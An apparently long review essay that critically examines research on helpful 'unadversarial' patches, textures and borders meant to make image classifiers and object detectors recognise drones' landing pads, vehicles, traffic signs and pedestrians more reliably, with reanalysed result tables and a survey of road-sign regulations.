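Pasting a square patch onto a photograph leaves out much of what affects how a real object looks, such as perspective, shadow and distance. Salman and colleagues therefore made textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, and placed them in a city built in AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for drones and other vehicles. They photographed each object from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations, which gives 5,000 pictures for each weather setting.

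The classifier recognised the textured warplane more often than the ordinary one at every level of fog and dust. (The paper's main text mentions snow and fog, but the charts show dust and fog.) The ordinary plane was dark, and dark objects are hard to see in the simulator, so the researchers also tested a white one. The classifier did even worse on the white plane than on the dark one, which suggests that brightness doesn't explain the textured plane's advantage.

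The minibus and the truck also gained in all conditions. The container ship was an exception, which the main text doesn't mention. According to a blog post by Salman and colleagues, the ordinary ship did slightly better than the textured one in light fog and dust, and worse only as conditions deteriorated.

These tests probably overstate how much a texture would help with a real vehicle. ImageNet classifiers learn from photographs, and they may recognise a warplane less easily from a rendering of a free mesh from the internet than from a photograph of a real one. Some of the gain could therefore come from compensating for the limits of computer graphics.

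### Landing a drone in fog

The landing test uses a network that outputs a position instead of a class. Salman and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with one that estimates how far the drone is from the pad, forwards or backwards and to either side. They collected 20,000 simulated views of a standard grey and white pad from above, trained the network on 80% of them, and evaluated it on the rest. The loss was the squared distance between the estimated and true positions.

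After training, they kept the network fixed and optimised the surface of the pad to lower the same loss. The result looks like tie-dye. During a landing, the network estimates the pad's position from the downward-facing camera, a standard controller turns the estimate into a velocity, and the process repeats until the drone is above the centre of the pad. The blog post gives the share of correct landings:

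| Weather | Standard pad | Optimised pad |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 60% | 100% |
| Denser fog | 0% | Over 70% |

The drone also landed faster on the optimised pad. Salman and colleagues don't say how many landings lie behind each percentage.

The objection that the pattern merely supplies the answer does not apply to the landing test, because the correct position changes with every frame and no fixed pattern can contain it. A patch for "tiger" can contain the whole answer, since the answer is always "tiger". The landing pad's pattern has to make the pad easier to locate, which is a real improvement in what the camera can measure.

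The main weakness is the comparison with a single grey and white pad. Bold colours might stand out in fog however they are arranged. Although the group had tried a white plane, they didn't try the bright yellow pad from their own example. They also didn't land the drone on a pad with an AprilTag or another fiducial marker, or retrain the network on foggy pictures, which is what many engineers would try first.

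Fiducial markers are still common on landing pads. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026) describes a small drone that lands on a larger one in flight. A camera reads a QR code on the deck up to 30 times a second, and the system combines the result with precise satellite positioning. The median landing error was 6.62 cm over 2,000 trials. *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026) proposes a landing-pad design based on ArUco markers, which are square black-and-white codes similar to AprilTags.

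Marker designers have, however, adopted part of the idea. According to *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (2026), neural-network detectors let designers use custom markers instead of a fixed coding scheme and optimise the whole system together. *Ninja Codes* (2025) uses neural networks to generate inconspicuous markers for tracking an object's position and orientation. Salman and colleagues had left the joint design of pattern and network for future work. Joint design should perform better than fitting a pattern to a fixed network, but it loses the advantage of working with a network that somebody else has already deployed.

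### Printed patches on four household objects

For a test outside the simulator, Salman and colleagues printed four patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and a container of eggnog. These were the patches from the ImageNet benchmark, with no extra training to prepare them for printing or real lighting. The group photographed each object with a phone from 18 camera positions, once with the patch and once without, and gave the photographs to a ResNet-18. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

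| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| All four | 27 of 72 (38%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |

The coffee pot and the warplane were each classified correctly in only three more photographs with the patch, which could easily be luck. Suppose the patch makes no real difference, so that when only one of the two photographs from a position is classified correctly, it is equally likely to be either one. If only three positions differ, all three will favour the patch one time in eight. For the eggnog, which gained four photographs, the chance is one in sixteen. Both chances are higher if some positions went against the patch, which the published percentages don't show.

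By contrast, the patch almost certainly helped the classifier recognise the toy racing car in these surroundings. Even in the least favourable case that fits the percentages, it corrected the classifier's answer on 14 photographs and made it wrong on three. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time.

It is harder to estimate how much a patch would help with another object, because only four objects were tested. More photographs of the same toy improve the estimate for that toy but provide little information about others. Recognition improved for all four objects, which is encouraging, but the gains ranged from 17 to 61 percentage points.

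The published accuracy figures for the car also vary. In the first version of the paper by Salman and colleagues, a caption gives 27% without the patch, while the table beside it gives 22%. The difference could be a single photograph, since four out of 18 is 22.2% and five out of 18 is 27.8%. Their blog post gives 46% without the patch and 96% with it. Neither percentage matches a whole number of photographs out of 18, so these figures presumably come from a different set. The patch raises accuracy by at least 50 percentage points in every version, so the discrepancies don't undermine the main result for the car.

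A more important gap is that every photograph shows either the optimised patch or no patch. Any colourful sticker might change the classifier's answer by hiding part of the object or altering how the phone sets its exposure. Photographs with an ordinary sticker of the same size and similar colours would test this. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) includes such a control for attacks on software that finds vehicles in aerial images. In its digital tests, patches without an optimised pattern generally reduced detection less than optimised ones in the same places, so most of the effect came from the pattern. The pattern probably also accounts for most of the racing car's gain, given how large that gain was, but it is unclear whether the same is true of the coffee pot and the warplane.

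Salman and colleagues have published code for their main results, and the test with printed patches needs only a phone, a printer and a few toys. Repeating it with more objects and an ordinary sticker would be cheap.

### Patches designed from several views

Pestana and colleagues doubt that patches made by pasting squares onto photographs will work well in the real world, because the training doesn't include changes in viewpoint or lighting. They create their "assistive signals" with a differentiable renderer instead. In each round, the renderer produces 15 pictures of an object from different angles and under different lighting, and the method adjusts a patch on the object's surface to lower the loss across all of them.

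They compared these patches with ones made from flat photographs. The test used five computer-modelled objects, each seen from three views with different lighting, and a network called DenseNet121. The table counts the views in which the network gave the correct class:

| Object | No patch | Patch made from photographs | Patch made by rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
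| Traffic sign | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Car | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Aircraft carrier | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tram | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Of the network's eight mistakes, the rendered patches corrected all of them and the patches made from photographs corrected none. In the seven views that the network already got right, its average confidence was 0.59 with no patch, 0.63 with a patch made from photographs and 0.86 with a rendered patch.

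However, the two patches differ in training data as well as method. The rendered patch was trained on the same object used in the test, while the other was trained on photographs of many different objects in the same class. A patch fitted to one tram should do better on that tram even if viewpoint and lighting don't matter. Pestana and colleagues also don't say whether the three test views were new or resembled views used to make the patch. Testing the rendered patch on a different tram, seen from new angles, would show how much of the advantage comes from the three-dimensional method.

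They also state that patches made from flat images transfer poorly once printed, but they do not report testing any printed patches themselves. Salman and colleagues made their patches from flat images, and the patches raised the number of photographs of real objects that the classifier recognised from 27 to 48 out of 72. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, although patches designed in three dimensions might have done even better.

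Recent work on attacks supports the weaker claim that designing in three dimensions helps. *Tex3D* (2026) tests patterns that make robots with vision-based control models fail at their tasks. In simulation, flat patches caused failure 100% of the time under the original conditions, but only 67.4% of the time when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. With real objects, textures optimised in three dimensions caused failure in about 67% of trials, compared with 41–51% for flat patches and 50–57% for flat patches trained with random transformations. This suggests that random transformations recover only part of the loss. Helpful patterns are also seen from changing viewpoints, so they probably benefit from three-dimensional design too, though the figures may differ.

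Patches suit existing objects, while a manufacturer could build a texture into a new product. Pestana and colleagues made full-surface textures for cars, some of which contained recognisable car parts. The optimised texture for a plain car model with no door handles included door handles. The texture for a jeep with round headlights and a narrow grille showed rectangular headlights and a different grille, much like those of other jeep models. When the method could change only the bodywork, and not the windows, lights or tyres, the patterns looked more like noise. Pestana and colleagues suggest that the unchanged parts were already enough to identify the object as a car, so adding car parts to the texture was unnecessary.

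They call the recognisable patterns "robust designs" and hope that manufacturers can learn from them. The optimised textures for traffic lights, for example, favoured a black casing over grey or yellow. They acknowledge that this may reflect the traffic lights in the training photographs, in which case a manufacturer would be adapting its product to the contents of ImageNet. The evidence is also limited to a handful of chosen pictures, and they did not test whether a plain black casing or rectangular headlights would improve recognition on their own.

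### Whether the model recognises the object or the patch

When a classifier correctly labels a toy car with a patch on it, it might be recognising the car more easily, or it might be recognising the patch and ignoring the car. Results on the ImageNet benchmark don't show which is happening. Salman and colleagues allowed the patch to appear anywhere in the photograph, because most classification datasets don't record where the object is. A patch for "tiger" could raise accuracy even if it appeared in the sky above the tiger or covered the tiger's head.

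There is good reason to suspect that the patch alone could be enough. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made stickers that cause a classifier to report a class of the attacker's choice whatever else is in view. In their best-known demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker for "toaster" beside it, the network reported a toaster with 99% confidence. A survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes the objective behind such patches as an average over random images, transformations and positions, and the helpful patches use an average of the same kind. For a chosen class c, the two can be written side by side:

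- **Attack patch:** choose p to minimise the average of L(f(x with p pasted on), c) over *all* photographs x.
- **Helpful patch:** choose p to minimise the same average over photographs x *that show class c*.

Salman and colleagues argue that this difference in photographs matters a great deal. An attack patch for "toaster" has to override clear evidence of bananas, dogs and everything else, so training makes it dominate the picture. A helpful patch for "toaster" appears only beside toasters, so it never has to override such evidence.

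The loss function partly undermines this argument. With cross-entropy loss, each photograph pushes up the score of the correct class in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the classifier already gives that class. For a toaster recognised with probability 0.99, the push is proportional to 0.01, compared with 0.9 for one recognised with probability 0.1. The photographs where the classifier fails to recognise the object therefore shape the patch most. In those, the patch has to supply much of the evidence itself, often against a wrong class to which the classifier gives a higher probability.

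The most direct test of a patch is to put it on the wrong object. Salman and colleagues added this test to the final version of their paper, using CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-50. When the patch and the photograph belonged to the same class, the network was right 98.93% of the time. When the classes differed, it predicted the photograph's class 60.3% of the time, the patch's class 31.2% of the time, and some other class the remaining 8.5%.

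They conclude, correctly, that the model doesn't ignore the image. But such networks usually classify about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so a patch of the wrong class seems to have lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. In nearly a third of cases, the patch outweighed a photograph that clearly showed something else. It would presumably outweigh the object more often when fog or a strange angle makes the object harder to recognise, which is when people most want help. The balance could also be quite different for ImageNet or for printed patches on real objects.

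Three simple photographs would reveal more about the printed patches:

| Photograph | If the patch is enough on its own | If the patch only strengthens the object |
|---|---|---|
| Racing-car patch on an empty table | Classifier reports a racing car | Classifier doesn't report a racing car |
| Racing-car patch on the coffee pot | Classifier reports a racing car | Classifier reports a coffee pot |
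| Racing car with the patch lying beside it | Patch helps about as much as when attached | Patch may help less |

The empty table is the cleanest of these tests, because there is no object to recognise. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Pestana and colleagues report it. The closest test in either paper is the one with conflicting classes on CIFAR-10. For a full texture, the equivalent would be to put the warplane's texture on the bus.

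Other evidence suggests that a classifier can sometimes give an object's label when the object isn't visible. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reversed gradient steps to turn photographs into very different images that still received the original label. They found such images spread widely through the space of possible inputs, not only close to real photographs. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues applied a strong aid, a network still labelled the image "otterhound" with high confidence after the dog had disappeared. Both experiments changed the whole image, so they show that a pattern can replace the object, but not that a small patch can.

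Pestana and colleagues worried about misuse and wanted their patches to have little or no effect on objects of other classes. They trained each patch made from photographs only on images of its own class. They also covered random parts of the training photographs, so that the patch would encode enough information about the class without fitting particular images too closely. These two measures may work against each other. When most of a motorbike is covered, the patch has to supply almost all the evidence for "motorbike", which makes it more likely to work on other objects too. Pestana and colleagues didn't test their patches on objects of other classes.

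For some uses, it does not matter whether the classifier responds to the object or the patch. Warehouse robots that need to recognise a box can use either, just as they could use a QR code. A patch has an advantage over relying entirely on QR codes, because the classifier can still recognise the box itself if something hides the patch.

Whether the classifier relies on the patch or the object matters more when the label guides a safety decision. If it relies mostly on the patch, the 31.7-point gain on corrupted pictures mainly measures how well the patch survives fog and blur, and the classifier is no better at recognising the object itself. A patch can also fall off or end up on something else. Anyone could photograph a patch designed for stop signs, print a copy and put it on the back of a van. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the van would sometimes be classified as a stop sign, even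 though nobody designed the patch as an attack.

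## Printed borders for traffic signs, and whether the help carries over to other models

Traffic signs seem well suited to helpful patches, because a road authority knows what every sign means and cars have to read signs in snow and glare. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey from October 2026, lists bad weather, partly hidden signs and differences between countries among the weak points of the standard sign-reading methods. But the authority doesn't know which networks the passing cars run, so a pattern on a sign has to help networks that its designer has never had access to.

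In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) designed printed borders for signs and tested them on networks other than the ones used to make them. Their group, mostly at Beihang University in Beijing, is separate from the Wang and colleagues who later made protecting photographs faster.

### How the border is made

The border surrounds the object like a picture frame, so people can still see the sign. The patch formula stays the same except for the mask m, which now marks out a narrow frame. The border takes up a fifth of the image, which makes it about two pixels wide on a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photograph. These photographs have no blank margin, so the border replaces whatever was at the edge, which may include an ear or a wingtip.

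Each class gets its own border. The first stage uses no photographs at all. A network called VGG-19 looks at the border with nothing inside it, and the method adjusts the border to lower this loss:

class-pattern loss = −log(probability of class k, given the border alone)

This turns the empty-table test into a training goal. A network should recognise the border as "no entry" before anyone puts a "no entry" sign inside it, so much of the later gain may come from the network recognising the border rather than the sign.

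The second stage uses photographs and up to four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, and two small networks designed for phones, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current border once for each classifier.
2. Adjust each copy on photographs of the class, so that its own classifier becomes more confident of the right answer.
3. Change the shared border so that pictures carrying it have similar Gram matrices to pictures carrying the copies.
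4. Start the next round from the new shared border.

A Gram matrix is a table of products that records which features of an image go together. Researchers who transfer the style of one picture to another usually compute it from a network's internal features. The formula that Wang and colleagues give uses pixel colours instead. For two positions p and q, the entry is:

G(p, q) = red(p) · red(q) + green(p) · green(q) + blue(p) · blue(q)

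Two bright red pixels give a large entry, while a pure red pixel and a pure blue pixel give zero. The loss is the squared difference between the two matrices, averaged over the copies.

Wang and colleagues argue that different networks share a "global perception" of an object, and that this loss helps the border capture it. If their code follows the formula, there is a simpler explanation. The photograph inside the frame is the same in every comparison, so a border pixel's products with the inner pixels can usually match the copy's products only if the pixel matches the copy's colour. When the four copies disagree, the best match is close to their average, so the shared border would be a compromise between them, which could still be useful.

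### Results on the network used to make the border

The simplest test uses the same classifier to design the border and to classify the images that have it. The table compares accuracy with the border to accuracy with patches made by the method of Salman and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

| Network | No border | Salman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
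|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.67% | 94.93% | 98.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.51% | 78.83% | 90.90% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 49.71% | 87.96% | 93.06% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 52.04% | 90.26% | 93.94% |

The borders also helped against attacks. When Wang and colleagues added an adversarial patch to the photographs, ResNet-50 got 53.51% right without a border and 92.22% with one.

The figures for both methods in the table may be too high because of the order in which the corruption and the border were added. Wang and colleagues define the task as adding a border to a picture that already contains the corruption. If their experiments followed that definition, the simulated fog never covered the border. Real fog on a road would cover it, and the simulated fog did so in the original tests by Salman and colleagues.

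### When a different network reads the border

The next table shows accuracy on clean photographs when a border made for one network was used with another. Each cell gives the accuracy for Salman and colleagues' method, then for Wang and colleagues' method.

| Border made with | VGG-16 reads it | ResNet-50 reads it | ShuffleNet-V2 reads it | MobileNet-V3 reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No border | 92.67% | 94.65% | 92.33% | 93.65% |
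| VGG-16 | 99.60 / 99.98% | 81.07 / 84.03% | 66.32 / 69.85% | 69.58 / 77.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.21 / 72.44% | 99.23 / 99.93% | 77.35 / 83.37% | 67.92 / 78.45% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 56.12 / 62.30% | 87.79 / 89.57% | 99.56 / 99.96% | 69.48 / 76.41% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 68.57 / 71.16% | 84.45 / 86.13% | 71.76 / 74.51% | 99.93 / 99.99% |

With both methods, accuracy fell in all twelve pairs where the two networks differed. On average, it dropped from 93% without a border to 72% with the method of Salman and colleagues and 77% with the newer one.

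On corrupted photographs, where people would most want the help, the newer borders lowered accuracy in eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception was ShuffleNet-V2, whose accuracy rose from 49.71% to 52.33% when the border was made with ResNet-50. A border could also make an attack more effective. With a border made for VGG-16, ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with an adversarial patch fell from 53.51% to 27.12%.

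Wang and colleagues' borders usually did better than the rival patches, which they present as evidence of better transfer. But a road authority would compare the border with leaving the sign alone, and on that comparison, a border made with one network would make most cars using other networks read signs less well.

Some of the damage surely comes from covering part of the picture. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a plain grey frame of the same size, which would measure that loss, but their table allows a rough estimate. With a border made for ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet-50 still got 89.57% right, about five points below its score with no border. If that border's pattern neither helped nor hurt ResNet-50, the whole drop came from hiding the edge of the picture. The border made for VGG-16 hides the same pixels but lowers ResNet-50's score by 10.6 points, so about half of that loss would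 come from the pattern.

This split could be wrong in either direction. For example, the ShuffleNet-V2 border may have helped ResNet-50 a little, hiding a larger loss from covering the edge. The split also applies only to ResNet-50. VGG-16 lost at least 20 points with every border made for another network, and it may depend more on the edges of the picture. The table does show that the pattern matters, because the same network scored quite differently with borders of the same shape.

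Attackers have a similar problem. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that perturbations made in many small steps tend to overfit the network they were made with. Attackers can reduce this overfitting by randomly resizing and shifting the image during the search, or by optimising against several networks at once.

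### Training on four networks together

Wang and colleagues took the second approach and made one set of borders with all four classifiers. This removed the harm on clean photographs, where each classifier scored between 98.82% and 99.68%. The next table gives accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Network | No border | Salman and colleagues, four networks | Wang and colleagues, four networks | Wang and colleagues, this network only |
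|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.67% | 70.36% | 91.02% | 98.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.51% | 62.55% | 76.04% | 90.90% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 49.71% | 54.48% | 83.26% | 93.06% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 52.04% | 36.38% | 87.37% | 93.94% |

The shared border costs each network 7 to 15 points compared with a border of its own, but it's still far better than no border. (In their results for four networks, Wang and colleagues swap the no-border scores of ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. The difference is too small to matter here.)

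Salman and colleagues' method does surprisingly badly in this test. Its patch lowered MobileNet-V3's accuracy by almost 16 points on corrupted pictures and about 20 on clean ones, even though MobileNet-V3 was one of the four networks used to make the patch. Wang and colleagues blame the simple averaging of the four networks' losses. But averaging usually works for attackers, so another possible cause is that Salman and colleagues' method was poorly tuned for the test. The new method's lead may therefore be smaller than it appears.

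Experiments that add one component at a time show more clearly what helped. Wang and colleagues made borders with ResNet-50 and tested them on corrupted pictures with the other three networks. Matching Gram matrices raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, and adding the class-pattern stage raised it by a further 11.8. The larger improvement in transfer therefore came from the stage that makes the border recognisable by itself, even though the Gram matrices were supposed to provide the transfer. Part of the reason may be that the class-pattern stage uses another network, VGG-19, so a "single-model" border is in fact made with two.

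All four networks in the table were used to make the border, so their results don't test how well it would work on an unknown car's network. Wang and colleagues write that borders made with more networks also work better on networks left out of training, but they give no figures and refer readers to a supplement. The supplement posted for *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022) contains an earlier, anonymous version of the paper and an outline of the algorithm, but not those figures. The claim is plausible, because attackers have found the same with their own perturbations. But a border made with one network does much worse on other networks than a bare sign, so a border made with several could improve on that and still be worse than no border.

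The missing experiment is to make the border with three of the networks, test it on the fourth, and repeat this with each network left out in turn. Wang and colleagues made borders with one, two and three networks, so they may already have the results.

### Three real signs

For the physical test, the researchers printed borders on a laser printer and fitted them to three campus signs: a speed limit of 20, "no entry", and "go straight or left". They photographed each sign bare, with a rival patch, and with the new border. They did this in ordinary conditions, in snow, in strong brightness, and with an adversarial patch stuck to the sign. They photographed each combination at three distances (0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre) and three angles, which gave nine photographs per combination and 324 in total.

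The table below gives the published percentages as counts. Each cell shows the number of correct answers out of nine for the bare sign, Salman and colleagues' patch, and the new border, in that order.

| Sign | Ordinary | Snow | Brightness | Adversarial patch | Total out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 4 / 3 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 5 | 3 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 12 / 9 / 18 |
| No entry | 8 / 7 / 9 | 7 / 8 / 9 | 8 / 8 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 6 | 27 / 26 / 33 |
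| Straight or left | 4 / 4 / 5 | 3 / 1 / 6 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 3 / 7 | 12 / 11 / 24 |

In total, the classifier read 51 of 108 photographs correctly with bare signs, 46 with the rival patch and 75 with the new border. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.86%, which is the percentage-point gain over the rival patch. The gain over bare signs is 22 points.

Nine photographs are too few to show much on their own. Each one changes the score by 11 percentage points, and five correct out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%. Even the largest improvements over the bare sign, from two correct to six and from three to seven, would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the border made no difference.

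The rival patch did worse than the bare sign in six of the twelve combinations, better in three and the same in three. A difference of five photographs in 108 is well within chance, so the patch had no detectable benefit or harm.

The evidence for the new border is stronger, because it did better than the bare sign in all twelve combinations. That is very unlikely to be luck for these three signs. But there were only three signs, and all the photographs of one sign share the same border, surroundings and printer.

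Two features of the test limit what it means for driving. Cars must read signs from much further away than one metre, and at that distance a thin printed pattern would shrink to a few pixels. The bare signs also scored oddly low, with only 16 of 27 correct in ordinary conditions. The borders came from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs, and Yang (2024), in *RED*, reports that a simple network classifies 99% of ordinary GTSRB pictures correctly. The campus signs may have looked different from German ones, in which case the border may partly have been making up for a classifier trained on another country's signs.

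### Designing the sign and the classifier together

Newer work on signs avoids the transfer problem by training the classifier on the new design. To resist stickers that an attacker might put on a sign, Yang replaces its plain background with a grid of coloured squares, different for each type of sign, and optimises the colours and the classifier together.

The defence works by showing the classifier many small pieces of the picture separately and taking a majority vote, so that a sticker spoils only the pieces it touches. Ordinary signs suit this badly, because a small piece of a stop sign may be nothing but red. With the coloured grid, nearly every piece carries enough information to identify the sign. The table gives accuracy for a collection of 16 types of US sign:

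| Sign and method | No attack | Attack patch over 10% of the picture | Attack patch over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign, whole picture | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Ordinary sign, majority vote | 82% | 75% | 63% |
| Coloured grid, majority vote | 99% | 99% | 95% |

When each piece showed 13% of the picture, the classifier identified 96% of pieces from US signs with a three-by-three grid, 90% with the finer ten-by-ten grid, and 50% with the ordinary design. Yang also printed eight of the signs and took about 50 photographs of each in different places and weather. Accuracy under the various attacks was between 93% and 99%. That is much firmer evidence than nine photographs per cell, but the classifier had learned the new signs in training, and the classifier in a car already on the road would have to be trained on them first.

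A coloured grid may also confuse drivers. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) changed only the symbols and their colours on seven European-style signs. They chose each symbol from the original and five alternatives, then alternated between training a robust classifier and adjusting the colours to lower its loss under attack. When attackers used four stickers covering about 5% of the picture, the new designs raised accuracy from 67.53% to 83.86%. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, a second set of designs raised it from 49.25% to 74.43%. Accuracy without an attack also rose.

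In another test, random colours and a set of strongly contrasting colours both gave less robustness than leaving the colours alone and improving only the symbols. The benefit therefore came from the optimisation, not from brightness or contrast in general, at least in these computer-generated pictures.

People could still read the signs. In an online study, 108 participants first saw a legend explaining the seven signs and then classified 14 pictures. They were right 94% of the time with ordinary signs, 93% with signs designed to resist stickers and 90% with signs designed to resist AutoAttack. They weren't driving, and the study didn't measure how quickly they answered.

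The most useful evidence on transfer comes from a new classifier trained from scratch on the finished signs. Against AutoAttack, it scored within about three points of the classifier used to design them. The design process also worked with two other kinds of network, although Shua, David and Sharif ran it again for each one. This suggests that a road authority could publish the new signs and let carmakers train on them, instead of guessing what every carmaker's network responds to. Doing so would require replacing the signs and updating the cars.

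### What road authorities allow

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* is the US national standard for signs and road markings. Its 11th edition, which took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023), has a new part on automated vehicles. Maryland's transport department describes this part as the first US regulatory standard to offer guidance on preparing roads for such vehicles (Maryland DOT, 2024). California's version, published by the state's transport department, doesn't require agencies to use the part's provisions when they accommodate automated vehicles (Caltrans, 2026).

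Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) requires that any "scanning graphic" an agency puts on a sign to support automated driving be invisible to people and not make the sign look worse to road users. The rule was probably written with codes such as QR codes in mind, but it would also seem to cover a visible border that helps a network recognise a "no entry" sign. Ink that shows up only in infrared might comply, but cars would need cameras that could detect it.

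In the same chapter, Caltrans advises agencies to consider much simpler measures: road lines at least 6 inches wide, uniform contrast markings on pale road surfaces, and reflective borders that help sensors detect traffic signals. These borders are the same for every signal, so they draw attention to the object without encoding its class. The title of *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure* (2024) reflects a similar concern with contrast (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). None of these measures depends on the gradients of a particular network, and most should help human drivers too.

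The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* (2019) changed the bloc's rules on road safety. Its article on *Road markings and road signs* requires member states to pay attention to how easily human drivers and driver-assistance systems can read signs and markings. It also required a group of experts to assess by June 2021 whether Europe should have common specifications. Mediafax's *EC asks Romania and France to correctly transpose EU rules* reports that the European Commission has since sent Romania a formal notice for not correctly adopting provisions that include this one.

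For speed limits, the EU has also addressed the problem through its rules for cars. Its technical rules for speed-assistance systems list the speed-limit signs used in each member state, according to NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. Carmakers can therefore check which existing signs their systems will encounter.

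## Patches that help detectors find people and household objects

A classifier can name a traffic sign only after something has picked the sign out of the street scene. An object detector is a model that does this. It finds the objects in a picture, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each one, and names it. In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (2023), Si, Li and colleagues made patches that help detectors. Their main example is a raincoat with a printed pattern that makes its wearer easier for self-driving cars to detect. The wearer knows the correct label in advance because it is always "person".

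### Why a detector is harder to help than to attack

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The usual score for a box is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover together. If the correct box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, a predicted box of the same size scores 0.67 when it is 20 pixels too far to the left and 0.43 when it is 40 pixels too far. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the second prediction counts as a miss, even if the detector is 99% confident that the box contains a person.

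The loss therefore has two parts:

detection loss = localisation loss + confidence loss

The localisation loss is high when a box is in the wrong place or is the wrong size. The confidence loss is high when the detector gives the correct class a low confidence. An attacker can make the detector miss a person by raising either loss. A helpful patch has to keep both low, so Si and colleagues expected helpful patches to transfer between detectors less easily than attacks.

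### How the patch is made

The experiments used two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN. SSD predicts all its boxes in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them and adjusts their boxes. The photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with a labelled box around each object. Si and colleagues chose seven categories that are easy to find in real life: person, bus, cup, bottle, bowl, laptop and chair.

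Each category gets one patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The method is the same as for classifier patches, but with the detection loss in place of the classifier's. The main difference is that in every training photograph, the method pastes a copy of the patch in the middle of each object of that category, scaled to half the shorter side of the object's box. To train a patch for a corruption such as frost, the method then adds the corruption to the whole picture, including the patches.

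With this scaling, a patch covers a quarter of a square box and a smaller share of a longer one. It covers a twelfth of the box around a standing person if that box is three times as tall as it is wide.

In a crowd, one person's patch may hide part of another's. The method computes the gradient through all the copies at once, so hidden parts of a copy contribute nothing to the update. According to its supplementary material, *Angelic Patches* left out objects with sides shorter than 12 pixels because a patch does not shrink well to that size.

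With this placement, the patch's position and size reveal the centre of the correct box and the length of its shorter side, leaving only the longer side unknown. Some of the improvement in box accuracy may come from this. A patch printed on a jacket would give similar information about a person standing in the open, but less about someone half hidden by a parked car, because the middle of the visible part is no longer the middle of the jacket. Si and colleagues also tried random positions within the box and report that the patch still helped, which suggests that exact centring isn't essential.

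### Results with frost added to the photographs

Si and colleagues call a patch "corruption-aware" if they trained it with the same corruption they later tested it on, and "corruption-agnostic" if they trained it on clear pictures. They scored both kinds with two standard measures. Average recall reflects how many real objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit. Average precision also accounts for false detections. Both measures average over ten cut-offs for intersection over union, from 0.5 to 0.95, so a high score requires accurate boxes.

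The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN under frost, averaged over the seven categories.

| How the patch was trained | Average precision, without → with patch | Average recall, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|
| With frost | 14.0 → 22.0 | 27.0 → 41.1 |
| On clear pictures | 14.3 → 17.8 | 26.6 → 37.9 |

The patch trained on clear pictures raised recall four-fifths as much as the other patch did, but raised precision less than half as much. It still helped the detector find many objects it would otherwise have missed, but it may have done less to remove false detections or to raise the confidence of correct boxes above that of wrong ones.

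The gains from training with frost varied widely between categories. Average precision rose from 9.8 to 25.3 for laptops, from 33.4 to 39.5 for people, and only from 12.8 to 13.8 for cups. SSD gained less overall. Averaged across its seven categories, precision rose from 14.6 to 18.4 and recall from 31.5 to 39.2.

Detecting people who take up few pixels is important for road safety, because they are often far enough away for a car to stop in time. For the smallest people in the photographs, the patch raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 1.9 to 12.1, but the detector still missed most of them.

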